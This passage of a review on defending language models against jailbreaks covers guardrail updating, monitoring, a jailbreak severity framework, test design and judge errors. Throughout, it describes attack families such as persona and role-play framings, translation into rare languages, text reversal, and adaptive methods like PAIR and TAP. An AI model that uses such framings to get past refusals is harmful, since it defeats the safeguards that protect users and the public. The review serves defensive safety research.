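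Dividing the attacks by date is more realistic than dividing them at random, because a deployed guardrail can only learn from past attacks. But the later attacks were aimed at the old system, so nobody had adapted to the retrained classifier. Many of the same people probably contributed to both halves and may have reused their ideas.

Creating a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although Anthropic says deploying it can take days. The update also raised the false-positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic believes generating more harmless text about advanced biology would probably fix this. An update against a role-play attack would similarly need harmless role-play examples, which a developer in a hurry may not have ready.

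Retraining on variants isn't the only kind of update, since developers can also change the written rules behind Constitutional Classifiers.

### Keeping lessons outside the model's weights

A developer can update a guardrail without retraining by keeping a collection of known attacks that the guardrail uses to assess each prompt. New entries take effect immediately, staff can remove bad ones, and the same collection can protect other models. Retraining instead stores what the developer has learned in a model's weights, which are hard to read or edit. Researchers have also built self-updating defences for role-playing agents.

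*Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) combined this idea with co-training. In its system, EvoSafety, the attacker has a library of skills. Each skill is a program that rewrites requests, along with a written description of its strategy. For each harmful request, the system retrieves two skills and shows the attacker what they produced and whether it worked on a stand-in model. The attacker then writes its own version. If it stops finding new attacks, the researchers can add skills to the library without retraining the attacker. This is a sensible response to the loss of variety in other co-training projects.

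The defender is a small separate model that never answers users. It retrieves the two past attacks most similar to the user's prompt from a memory bank, then writes a short text to go in front of the prompt. In Steer mode, the main model reads this text along with the prompt, which is meant to bring out the main model's own refusals. In Guard mode, the system blocks the prompt if the text seems likely to cause a refusal. Neither mode changes the main model's weights.

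The attacker's reward includes a check that the rewrite still resembles the original request:

reward = J if sim(a, r) > τ, and 0 otherwise

Here a is the rewrite, r is the original request, sim measures how similar they are, and τ is a threshold. J is a judge's score for the answer, which is 0 if the answer is safe, 0.5 if it is controversial and 1 if it is unsafe. CHASE judged whether the answer served the original aim, whereas EvoSafety checks the rewrite, so it can discard one that has drifted without first generating an answer. This may be a problem for fiction, because a one-line request hidden in a long story might score low on similarity to the original. A strict threshold would then discard the kind of attack that matters most for a defence against role-play.

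The defender earns up to 1 point for a safe response to an attack. For a harmless question, it earns nothing if the main model's answer is wrong, and this much if the answer is right:

0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − answer length / maximum length)

A correct answer at half the maximum length therefore earns 0.9. All the harmless questions in this stage of training were school maths problems. These have answers that a program can check, and a short solution is usually as good as a long one. Neither is true of a story, so this reward can't teach the defender which stories to allow, and might even lead it to write text that makes stories shorter.

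Zhang and colleagues report that Guard mode defended against 99.61% of attacks, a 14.13% improvement on Qwen3Guard-8B, a detector with more than twice as many parameters. They kept some skills out of training to test generalisation, and report that it defended against 98.83% of unseen attacks. However, Qwen3Guard both supplied the training rewards and judged the results, which gave EvoSafety the same advantage that MAGIC had. They tested ordinary ability with school maths and multiple-choice exam questions, which show almost nothing about how often the system would block harmless fiction.

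### GuardrailAgent

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a guardrail that learns only by adding to its records. An off-the-shelf model, GPT-4.1-mini, consults three collections: known jailbreak prompts, summaries of attack strategies from research papers, and models' answers to successful jailbreaks.

The system first compares a user's prompt with the three most similar known jailbreaks and blocks it if the match is close. Otherwise, it compares the prompt with the strategy summaries, which can catch a familiar approach in new words. If the prompt passes both checks, the target model answers, and the system compares the answer with its collection of harmful answers.

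The system expands its collections by periodically searching for new datasets and papers. It also uses attacks that it initially missed. If the checks on a prompt miss an attack but the check on the answer catches it, the prompt becomes a candidate for the collection of known jailbreaks. The automatic search chooses datasets partly by popularity, which is a little worrying. If a popular dataset contained harmless role-play mislabelled as an attack, the system would start to treat similar role-play as an attack too.

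The table compares how well GuardrailAgent and Llama Guard 4, a detector from Meta, protected the open model ChatGLM3-6B. AIM is a fixed persona prompt that users have shared online.

| Test | GuardrailAgent | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All attacks detected | 93.9% | 72.0% |
| AIM | 100% | 49.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| TAP | 78.1% | 50.6% |
| PAIR | 75.6% | 66.9% |
| Harmless prompts flagged | 1.6% | 0.1% |

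Chang and colleagues also tested learning from mistakes alone, with no outside material to start from. The detection rate for prompts rose from 3.3% to 80.0% after about 90 attacks. Detection of fixed personas quickly approached 100%, because copies of such a prompt are almost identical. Detection was much weaker for PAIR and TAP, which write a new prompt for each request. The method would probably work well against people who copy a persona from a forum, but less well against someone who writes an original story.

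The system must also detect its mistakes to learn from them. Among attacks that had drawn harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, the prompt checks missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of those. The fully prepared system therefore learned nothing from about five in six of the attacks that its prompt checks missed.

Chang and colleagues tried paraphrasing jailbreaks to make them less like the stored prompts. More of the paraphrased versions got past the first comparison, but the strategy summaries caught enough of them that overall detection improved. The paraphrasing targeted only the first comparison, so it is a fairly weak test of the defence against an attacker who knows how the whole system works. They also deliberately chose target models with weak safety training. All three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, are now old, and the attacks that work on current models may look different.

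Of the 1,000 harmless prompts in the test, 100 were role-play versions of ordinary requests, so the 1.6% rate mostly describes other kinds of prompt. The checks were also slow, taking an average of 6.8 seconds for a prompt and another 3.6 for an answer, a delay most people chatting with a character would notice.

### Where new examples come from

A developer's own traffic is the most direct source of information for updating guardrails. Detectors that run during a conversation have to be fast and use little compute, but a stronger model can search stored conversations later. In October 2026, Anthropic published results for self-assessment, its method for flagging conversations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It also found misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

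That last result is the most useful one for updating guardrails, because existing detectors often miss new attacks. The percentages only measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so an attack that gets past both classifiers doesn't count as a miss. A 1% false positive rate would also flag 10,000 of every million harmless conversations, and training on those without checking them would teach the guardrail to block harmless requests. In Anthropic's safety evaluations, its models already grade Claude's responses and people check the grades. Confirming suspected jailbreaks calls for a similar combination of automatic and human judgement.

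Outside testers supply attacks that monitoring might take much longer to find. OpenAI used universal jailbreaks reported by the UK government's AI Security Institute to improve its monitoring. Anthropic lets researchers submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. In its report on ASL-3 safeguards, the company says it will watch for signs that universal jailbreaks are worth more on the black market than the bounties it pays.

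These programmes only help if researchers can use them easily. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that AI companies need better channels for reports from outsiders, and notes that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. The existing programmes also concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks, so they will produce few examples of other harms, such as a romantic role-play that turns into encouragement of self-harm. A developer who wants to prevent that has to find examples in ordinary traffic.

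### Deciding what to fix first

A company may receive more reports than it can handle at once. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026 to help developers rank these reports. According to Kumari, the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure the severity of attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard rating system for software vulnerabilities.

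The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3:

- **Capability gain** measures how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. A 3 means the model is about as capable as it would be without safeguards.
- **Capability scope** measures how widely the jailbreak works. A 0 means it works for one specific action or target, and a 3 means it works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
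- **Ease of deployment** measures how little skill and human effort it takes to use.
- **Ease of discovery** measures how easily an attacker could find it. A 3 means anyone can look it up.

The first two scores describe severity and the other two describe likelihood. Together they produce a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can move it. Suppose a persona prompt is widely shared online and works for any beginner, but only produces malware that is already freely available. It scores 0 for capability gain, so it ranks below a jailbreak that took experts weeks to find but unlocks nearly everything the model can do. The developer should still deal with the persona prompt, but through ordinary policies and security practices.

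Anthropic had published a similar draft in July. One of its examples is a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today it would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. The draft also lets assessors raise the final rating if no fix is likely soon, which matters for attacks that exploit something basic about how models work, as role-play attacks may well do.

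The Forum's framework covers only cyber misuse, so it would not help a developer rank a persona that elicits harassment or advice on poisons. None of its four scores reflects how much harmless use a fix would block, which could easily determine whether a fix for role-play is worthwhile. The Forum is accepting comments on the draft until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

### Attacks that succeed before the update

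Even a fast update comes too late to stop the first people who use a new attack. Peng and colleagues say that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. Rapid response works better when an attacker needs help over a long period, because the developer then has time to interrupt them.

Anthropic's argument for its ASL-3 safeguards depends on updating them after deployment. The company assumes that someone building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, and to make the model less capable when used. These limits might disrupt a long project, but the company admits that it is less sure of its safeguards against someone who needs help only briefly.

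The time it takes to notice an attack probably matters more than the time it takes to retrain. If a jailbreak circulates privately for a month, reducing retraining from three hours to one makes almost no difference. Average detection rates can also be misleading, because a monitor's chances of flagging repeated uses of the same attack aren't independent. If they were, a monitor with a 78% chance of flagging each use would miss three in a row only about 1% of the time. In practice, a monitor that doesn't recognise a new kind of story may miss it every time, and an attack that nobody detects never becomes training data.

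The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports on a gap in filtering that lasted for months. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations, and it marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the others came from deliberate testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic could check only because it had kept the transcripts. Keeping them reduces privacy, but it lets a developer search old conversations with a better detector and learn from attacks that the earlier detector missed.

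## How can one test whether a defence generalises?

Papers on defences often report results on "unseen" attacks, as Zhang and colleagues did for EvoSafety. But "unseen" can mean at least five things, and some kinds of unseen attack are much easier for a defence to handle than others.

### Five meanings of "unseen"

Suppose a model must never reveal a bakery's secret cake recipe. A jailbreak generator finds that the model gives the recipe away in stories about bakers, so the developer trains the model to refuse requests for those stories. The developer then tests the model on attacks that weren't in the training data. The table shows how these attacks could differ from the ones used in training.

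| What is new | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The request | A baker story that asks for a secret bread recipe | The model refuses more than the exact requests it trained on |
| The wording | The cake story again, in different words | The model hasn't just memorised the prompts |
| The attack method | Another program, which also writes baker stories | The defence doesn't depend on one generator's habits |
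| The strategy | A supposed food inspector asks for the recipe, with no story | The defence covers a way of asking that was absent from training |
| The attacker's behaviour | An attacker sees which attempts fail and changes its approach | The defence holds up against someone who is trying to beat it |

Attack methods are easy to hold out from training because each attack is already labelled with the program that generated it, but different methods can arrive at the same strategy. One program might mutate a large pool of prompts and keep those that score best, while another has a language model revise a single prompt after each refusal. Both search for prompts that the target model fails to refuse, so if the model is vulnerable to stories, both will probably end up with "write it as a story". A developer who trains on the mutated prompts and tests on the revised ones is then testing the defence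 against a strategy it was trained on.

In the CHASE study, Markasserithodi and colleagues held out five attack methods. They say that the framings their attacker discovered also recur in three of these, AutoDAN, TAP and PAP (a method based on persuasion), and suggest that this is why the defence carried over to those three. Their explanation is plausible, but if it is right, the result is evidence that the defence generalises to new methods, not to new strategies.

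*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports training a detector on three of four attack families and testing it on the fourth, for each family in turn. On average, it caught 99.98% of the attacks. However, all four families try to get a model to reveal its developer's hidden instructions, and they are grouped by the name of the attack method, so the detector may have seen strategies in training similar to those in the test.

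*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) notes that adversarial training often fails on newly developed jailbreaks. Yet according to the paper's project page, most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills. Both could be true if a model that has learned to resist two tactics separately still fails when an attacker combines them.

New requests can also be less varied than they look. Souly and colleagues found that 24 of the 520 requests in AdvBench, a popular test set, asked for instructions for making a bomb. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a public collection of attacks that all contained the same underlying request. A detector could catch every attack by recognising that request, so they built a replacement with 850 different requests.

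### Why fixed test sets overstate robustness

A fixed test set contains attacks written in advance, often by finding what worked on an older model. These attacks do not adapt to the defence, whereas a real attacker who gets a refusal can try something else. The success rate on a fixed set is therefore usually lower than a determined attacker could achieve.

Developers can also fit a defence to a test set without training on it. If they try 20 versions of a defence and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate on that set, some of the apparent improvement will be specific to the attacks in it.

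Defences can fail far more often against adaptive attackers than their original tests suggested. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attackers in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. For JBShield, a detector that reads a model's activations, the original paper had reported a 0% success rate in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) measured an average of 46.2% and a maximum of 53.4% against the detector, and up to 30.7% against the full defence. These rates are for determined attackers, and casual users would probably succeed much less often.

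### When the judge is wrong

The simplest judging error is to count empty compliance as success, as in the Scots Gaelic case. This can distort the ranking of jailbreak methods as well as inflate their success rates. Souly and colleagues compared how automatic judges and people ranked 17 jailbreak methods. A simple search for refusal phrases had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so it tended to rank the less harmful methods higher.

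Better judges still use different definitions of success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on the same human-labelled responses. One of them, JailbreakRadar, can count incomplete or fictionalised content as a success if it helps with the original request. Another, introduced in *JailMeter* (2026), requires a complete answer. If a character in a story recites half of the instructions, JailbreakRadar could count the attack as a success while JailMeter counts it as a failure.

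A judge's accuracy can also be misleading. In one of Mu's test sets, people had labelled 73 of the 330 responses as successful jailbreaks, and none of the responses were outright refusals. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was 85.5% accurate, but its precision (the share of flagged responses that were real successes) was only 64.7%. Mu's figures imply that it flagged about 85 responses, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. The best judge, JADES, wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the unsuccessful responses.

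Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of these errors:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Judging errors matter most for the strongest defences. If a judge has a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 5%, it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. When half of attacks really succeed, the measured rate is 47.5%, close to the true rate. When a defence reduces the true rate to 1%, the measured rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5.9%, and about 85% of the recorded successes are mistakes.

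A judge's error rates can also differ between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system. A defence that changes how a model writes could similarly appear to help because it changes the judge's mistakes.

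*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four judges did only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. It used 6,642 human labels, but people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most of the obvious refusals, so the result reflects the judges' accuracy on difficult cases rather than over a whole test. That is still worrying for role-play, where difficult cases are common. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so adding more judges isn't a substitute for human labels.

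The paper suggests multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision. This removes false successes but doesn't add back the successes the judge missed. In Mu's example, it would reduce the count from 85 to 55, whereas people found 73.

Using the same judge for training and testing makes its errors harder to notice. CHASE used StrongREJECT scoring to reward the attacker, to select refusals for the defender's training and to measure the final result. MAGIC and EvoSafety each used the same judge for training and testing too. If the judge fails to flag dangerous instructions recited by a character, training won't discourage such scenes and the test won't detect them.

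### Success rates that measure different things

Some papers give an attacker one attempt at each request, while others allow many and count a success if any of them works. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% and another 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt would have about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 independent attempts.

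They also sampled 50 responses to each of 160 requests without using a jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as harmful, compared with a reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The judges differed, so the gap is approximate, but a complicated attack should at least have to beat repeating the plain request.

Some of those 160 "harmful" requests were also harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. A defence that refuses too much scores better on a test that includes such requests.

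Similar attack success rates from two studies can measure different things. *Peer Pressure* (2026) reports a reduction from 36.0% to 4.6%, and Wen and colleagues had reported one from 36.5% to 2.3%. *Peer Pressure* explains that these results should not be compared because the methods differed. It put a trained guard in front of an unchanged model, tested all 1,725 items in a dataset and used WildGuard as the judge. Wen and colleagues retrained the model itself, tested only the harmful jailbreak prompts in that dataset and used Qwen3Guard as the judge.

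### How much a low success rate proves

Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks and they all fail. If each attack independently has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all 100 fail is (1 − p)^100. The upper limit on p at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If 100 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of failed attempts, so the developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower it to 0.1%.

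More attempts don't help much if they repeat the same few strategies. If the 100 attacks are ten versions each of ten strategies, the developer has sampled only ten strategies. Replacing 100 with 10 in the formula gives a limit of about 26%, so roughly a quarter of all strategies might still work. This limit also assumes that the ten are a random sample of what attackers might try, which nobody can guarantee. Tehabsim and colleagues caution that their confidence intervals don't measure uncertainty about unseen strategies.

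A very low success rate can also add up over many attempts. GPT-Red's success rate of 1 in 2,000 gave it about a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts, calculated like this:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 1 − 0.606 = 0.394

With 6,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%.

Real attempts usually aren't independent. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) scored ten responses to each prompt. Most prompts got the same score every time, but for nearly one in five the score ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. One response per prompt is too few to find such cases. An average success rate of 1 in 2,000 might also come from a single prompt that always works. An attacker who found that prompt would succeed every time, while repeating any of the other 1,999 would achieve nothing.

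### What different kinds of test can reveal

Fixed test sets are easy to run and repeat. They are useful for checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness, or for comparing two versions of a defence under the same conditions. But they can't show what an attacker would do after a refusal.

Automated attackers can respond to the defence and make thousands of attempts. A successful attack reveals a real weakness, provided the judge is right, but a failure may only mean that the attacker is poor at searching. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human testers as a group succeeded every time.

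An attacker that trained alongside the defence may also have forgotten approaches that still work. *FORK* (2026) trained attackers and guardrails in turn, then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. The third attacker was the strongest against the first three guardrails, but the second attacker was the strongest against the fourth. These tests used the training examples, so the results don't show how well the guardrails would generalise, but they do suggest keeping old attackers and testing each guardrail against all of them.

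Paid human testers are the best available source of new strategies, but they are expensive and their results are hard to repeat. The results depend heavily on the testers' skill, their pay and what counts as a success. Anthropic's bounty programme missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found in the same system. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers how the defence works, because real attackers may find out.

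In an arena, independently built attackers and defences can be tested against each other under the same conditions. In *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), an attacking program and a defending program compete over a shared target model, usually for 30 rounds. The target holds made-up secrets, so leaks can be checked against a known list. If the defence blocks an attack, the arena still generates and scores the target's response but doesn't deliver it. This shows whether the blocked attack would have succeeded.

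In one run, a minimal defence blocked nothing but still had a perfect record, because the target model itself refused all 30 attacks. The attack success rate against one weak defence was 0% with one target model and 70% with another. Testing a defence therefore requires a target that would answer the attacks without it, or the test mostly measures the target's own refusals.

Arena results can also vary a lot between runs. Three runs of one pairing gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%. If each round independently had a 13% chance of success, a 30-round run would have no successes only about 1.5% of the time. The results may vary more than this because the attacker learns from earlier rounds, so a bad start affects the rest of the run. Shen and colleagues used only one attacker in their main comparison and ran most pairings once. Their check for leaks also has no equivalent for most harmful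 fiction, which contains no planted secret to look for.

### A test design for role-play

To test whether a defence stops unfamiliar role-play, a developer should first label attacks by strategy. At least two people should read each prompt without knowing which program wrote it, and record whether it relies on a story, a persona, a professional pretext or something else. They should also record combinations, because a new mixture of familiar tactics is a different test from a new tactic. If the labellers often disagree, the categories are too vague to divide the data.

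The developer can then hold out whole strategies. To hold out professional pretexts, for example, the developer must remove every attack that uses one from the training data, whichever generator produced it, and shouldn't use such attacks to choose between versions of the defence. With 12 strategies, the developer could hold out three at a time and train four versions, so that each strategy is new to one of them. This is practical for a detector but may be too expensive for a large model. The original model may have learned about some of these strategies in earlier training, so the developer should also test that model without the defence.

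Each held-out attack needs a harmless look-alike with the same framing and a similar length. If the attack uses a long story about a chemist, the look-alike could be a similar story that asks for nothing dangerous. Without look-alikes, a defence could score well by refusing every story.

The developer also needs real role-play conversations, because examples written for testing can be too easy. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts. The detector then flagged about 12% to 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model it monitored. They also found that improving detection of one attack family could worsen detection of others, so the developer should report results for each family separately.

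After the fixed test, human and automated attackers should get a chance to adapt to the defence. They should know how it works, have a stated budget of attempts and be able to hold long conversations with the model. To put an upper bound of about 1% on a particular strategy's success rate, the developer needs around 300 independent attempts with no successes. Attempts that build on one another are still useful for finding weaknesses, but they don't count towards the 300.

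Finally, people should check a random sample of the responses, including ones that the automatic judge counted as safe. That judge should not have supplied rewards or selected data during training. The labellers need a written rule for fiction that separates a disturbing subject, such as a murder, from usable dangerous detail, such as a working recipe for poison. For each held-out strategy, the developer should report the success rate per attempt, the share of requests for which any attempt worked, the number of attempts allowed and the share of look-alikes refused.

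## Do defences stop attack methods they were not trained on?

Defences sometimes stop attack methods they were not trained on. A defence trained on varied attacks seems to give real protection against other methods that send a single prompt in ordinary prose. Guardrails have done much worse against attackers who adapt over a conversation. Some of the protection may also come from refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak, whether or not the request is harmful.

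### CHASE against five held-out methods

Markasserithodi and colleagues trained their defender, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, only on attacks from their own generator. They then tested it on five other methods, using 100 harmful requests from BeaverTails and 100 from JailbreakBench. PAIR and TAP revise a prompt based on the target's answers, AutoDAN evolves a pool of prompts, and PAP uses persuasion. The fifth translates the request into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani.

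The mean StrongREJECT score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. The table gives the scores by method, averaged over the two sets of requests. It also includes scores for a comparison model trained on PAIR's attacks and for CHASE's defender after two more rounds of training.

| Attack | Original model | Trained on PAIR | CHASE, round 1 | CHASE, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.667 | 0.138 | 0.508 | 0.248 |
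| TAP | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.270 | 0.086 |
| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 | 0.216 | 0.060 |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 | 0.270 | 0.093 |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| Mean | 0.479 | 0.342 | 0.272 | 0.115 |

In the first round, AutoDAN's score fell by 75% on JailbreakBench, while PAIR's fell by only 20% there and 28% on BeaverTails. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute PAIR's smaller drop to the fact that it adapts to refusals, whereas their defender had trained on single prompts. That can't be the whole explanation, because TAP adapts too and its score halved. The model trained on PAIR's attacks cut PAIR's score by 79%, so a defender can learn to resist PAIR, but training on CHASE's attacks did much less to build that resistance.

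CHASE's defender and the original model both refused 11% of PAIR's attacks on JailbreakBench, so the score fell only because the defender's answers were worse. For the four methods other than translation, the answers it did give scored 10% to 29% lower than the original model's. Some of this drop may be caution, but the defender also lost almost two points on MT-Bench, so it may have become worse at answering questions. If its answers had stayed as good, the score would have fallen by about 31% across these four methods instead of 46%.

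The translation attack became more successful on JailbreakBench, with its score rising from 0.040 to 0.115. The new level is too high to call negligible, as Markasserithodi and colleagues do, because the defender refused 77% of the translated requests, down from 92%, and its answers to the rest had an average score of 0.5. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning slightly weakened the model's safety in other languages. Fine-tuning is a likely cause, since the score rose by about as much for the model trained on PAIR.

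The paper's appendices are inconsistent about whether the generator was trained on JailbreakBench requests as well as those from BeaverTails. If it was, some of the test requests may not have been new. This can't explain the overall result, though, because the mean score on BeaverTails alone fell by 42%.

A standard set of PAIR attacks written in advance for other models also had a 0% success rate against the defender, but the defender refused the live version of PAIR only 11% of the time on JailbreakBench. The two tests used different judges, and there is no figure for the original model on the prewritten attacks, so it isn't clear how much the training contributed to the 0%.

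### Does the source of the training attacks matter?

Any large set of attacks might have produced the same 43.2% reduction, so Markasserithodi and colleagues tested whether their generator was useful by repeating the training process with attacks from PAIR instead. This reduced the mean score by 28.6%.

Most of that reduction came from PAIR itself, the only one of the methods this model was trained on. On the other four methods, training on PAIR reduced the mean score by only about 9%, compared with about 51% for CHASE. This is the paper's best evidence that the choice of training attacks matters.

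The comparison is weaker evidence about why CHASE helps. TAP extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once, so training on PAIR should help against it, yet TAP's score fell by only 11%. The PAIR attacks may have been few or very similar to each other, but Markasserithodi and colleagues don't give their number or measure their variety. A fairer comparison would use the same number of attacks drawn from several existing methods, or from WildTeaming's library of tactics. If that worked as well as CHASE, the benefit would come from variety, and a developer might not need to train a generator with reinforcement learning.

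The comparison also leaves out harmless requests. CHASE's defender refused most of the harmless fictional prompts in XSTest, but there is no such figure for the model trained on PAIR. CHASE's advantage may therefore come partly from refusing more prompts that look like jailbreaks, whether or not they are harmful, as WildTeaming's model did when it was trained only on harmful requests.

Markasserithodi and colleagues say that earlier projects typically trained and tested on the same attack family, citing R2D2 and CAT as examples. This understates the earlier work, because both methods were also tested against PAIR. CHASE adds a comparison between two sources of training attacks under otherwise identical conditions.

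### Two more rounds

The researchers then trained the generator against the improved defender, used its new successes to train the defender again, and repeated the cycle. The reduction in the mean score grew from 43.2% to 66.1%, and then to 76.0%. PAIR remained the most successful method, but its score was 63% lower than against the original model. Translated JailbreakBench requests still scored higher than before any training.

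In the first of these rounds, 51% of the generator's own attacks drew an answer, with a mean score of 0.47 across all attempts. By the third, 76% drew an answer, but the mean score had fallen to 0.22. Markasserithodi and colleagues take this as evidence that the generator could now achieve only weak successes against the defender. The generator may also have drifted towards less harmful requests, in which case the defender probably refused more harmless prompts too. The paper gives no false refusal rates or MT-Bench scores for the later rounds, so the 76% is hard to interpret.

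### Shared components or familiar attacks?

Markasserithodi and colleagues suggest that they got these results because different jailbreak methods rely on the same few components, such as the personas and hypothetical scenarios that their generator came to use. A defender that learns to handle these components would then also resist other methods that use them. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* makes the broader claim that most jailbreaks reuse a common set of skills.

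Another possible explanation is that prompts from TAP, AutoDAN and PAP look like the ones in CHASE's training set. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a review by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), observes that most attacks still depend heavily on strategies designed by people. These strategies often produce prompts that repeat the same patterns. If so, a defender could refuse prompts from all three methods without learning anything useful about a method that is really new.

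Both explanations fit CHASE's results, because an attack that shares components with the training set will usually resemble it too. But they predict different results for new combinations of components. Suppose every training attack uses either a persona or an academic pretext, but not both. A defender that has learned the components should block an attack that combines the two, but one that has learned what typical attacks look like might not. Markasserithodi and colleagues didn't label the held-out attacks by component, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

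The defender may have learned to recognise the components that jailbreaks share, such as personas and hypothetical scenarios, without learning what makes a request harmful. Markasserithodi and colleagues acknowledge that it classifies prompts by their framing and not by what the user intends. It would then generalise well to other jailbreaks, but it could also block harmless requests from users such as novelists, who use the same components.

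### Reasoning about how a prompt was disguised

In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the idea of shared components in training. They listed 21 "meta-operations", or basic ways of disguising a request, from a study of 13 jailbreak methods. These include replacing words, translating, reversing text, presenting the request as code, and placing it in a fictional or hypothetical scenario.

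Their model learns to reason about a prompt before responding. It considers the overall wording and context, then looks for parts that suggest one of the operations. From these it works out what the user is really asking for, and decides whether to refuse. The model first learns this from worked examples. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it earns 1 point for the right conclusion and 1 for consistent reasoning. It can also earn a bonus for naming an operation that isn't on the list:

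bonus = min(α × H, |r| / κ)

Here H measures how uncertain the model was about the words it used to name the operation, so more exploratory guesses get a larger bonus. The size of the bonus also depends on α. The standardised reward for the whole response is r, and κ is a number above 1 that keeps the bonus for any one operation smaller than the magnitude of r. However, the bonuses add up across operations. If κ is 2, a poor response with r = −1 can receive up to 0.5 for each new operation, so naming three could bring its total to +0.5. Training would then reinforce that response, so it would be safer to limit the total bonus.

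Pu and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on four attacks that they class as unseen. Without a defence, these attacks succeeded 45% to 94% of the time. After the full training, they succeeded 1.9% to 6.3% of the time, and attacks of the kinds used in training succeeded about 1% of the time or less.

The model had probably seen the main idea behind each of these four "unseen" attacks, though not the attacks themselves. One reverses text, which is on the list of operations. Two others phrase the request in a query language or as a function call, which is close to presenting it as code. The last uses a series of generated characters, and the list includes fictional scenarios. This is a fair test of whether knowing the components helps against new methods that use them, but it doesn't test attacks with a component missing from the list.

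Pu and colleagues also report an average improvement of more than 25% over other defences, but that average includes some very weak ones, which makes the comparison look more impressive than it is. SafeDecoding, which biases the model's choice of words towards safe replies, already reduced the success rate of the same four attacks to between 5% and 11%.

Their breakdown of the training stages, for Qwen 2.5 7B, suggests that the bonus for new operations helped. After training on the worked examples alone, the unseen attacks succeeded between 13% and 33% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this to between 8% and 22%, and adding the bonus took it below 5%. However, the final figures in this breakdown are identical to the main results for a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, so at least one set is probably a mistake. The main results for Qwen are slightly worse, at 2.5% to 6.3%,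 but would still be a clear improvement.

In perhaps the most informative experiment, Pu and colleagues trained a model on operations from two or three of five attack methods and tested it on the rest. Training on ReNeLLM and CodeAttack gave good protection against the methods left out, while training on PAIR and FlipAttack gave much less. They suggest this is because ReNeLLM and CodeAttack use nested scenarios and replace one piece of content with another, and one of the test attacks does something similar. FlipAttack's text rearrangement has less in common with the other methods. So protection seems to extend to attacks that share an underlying idea with the training data, even if the prompts look different.

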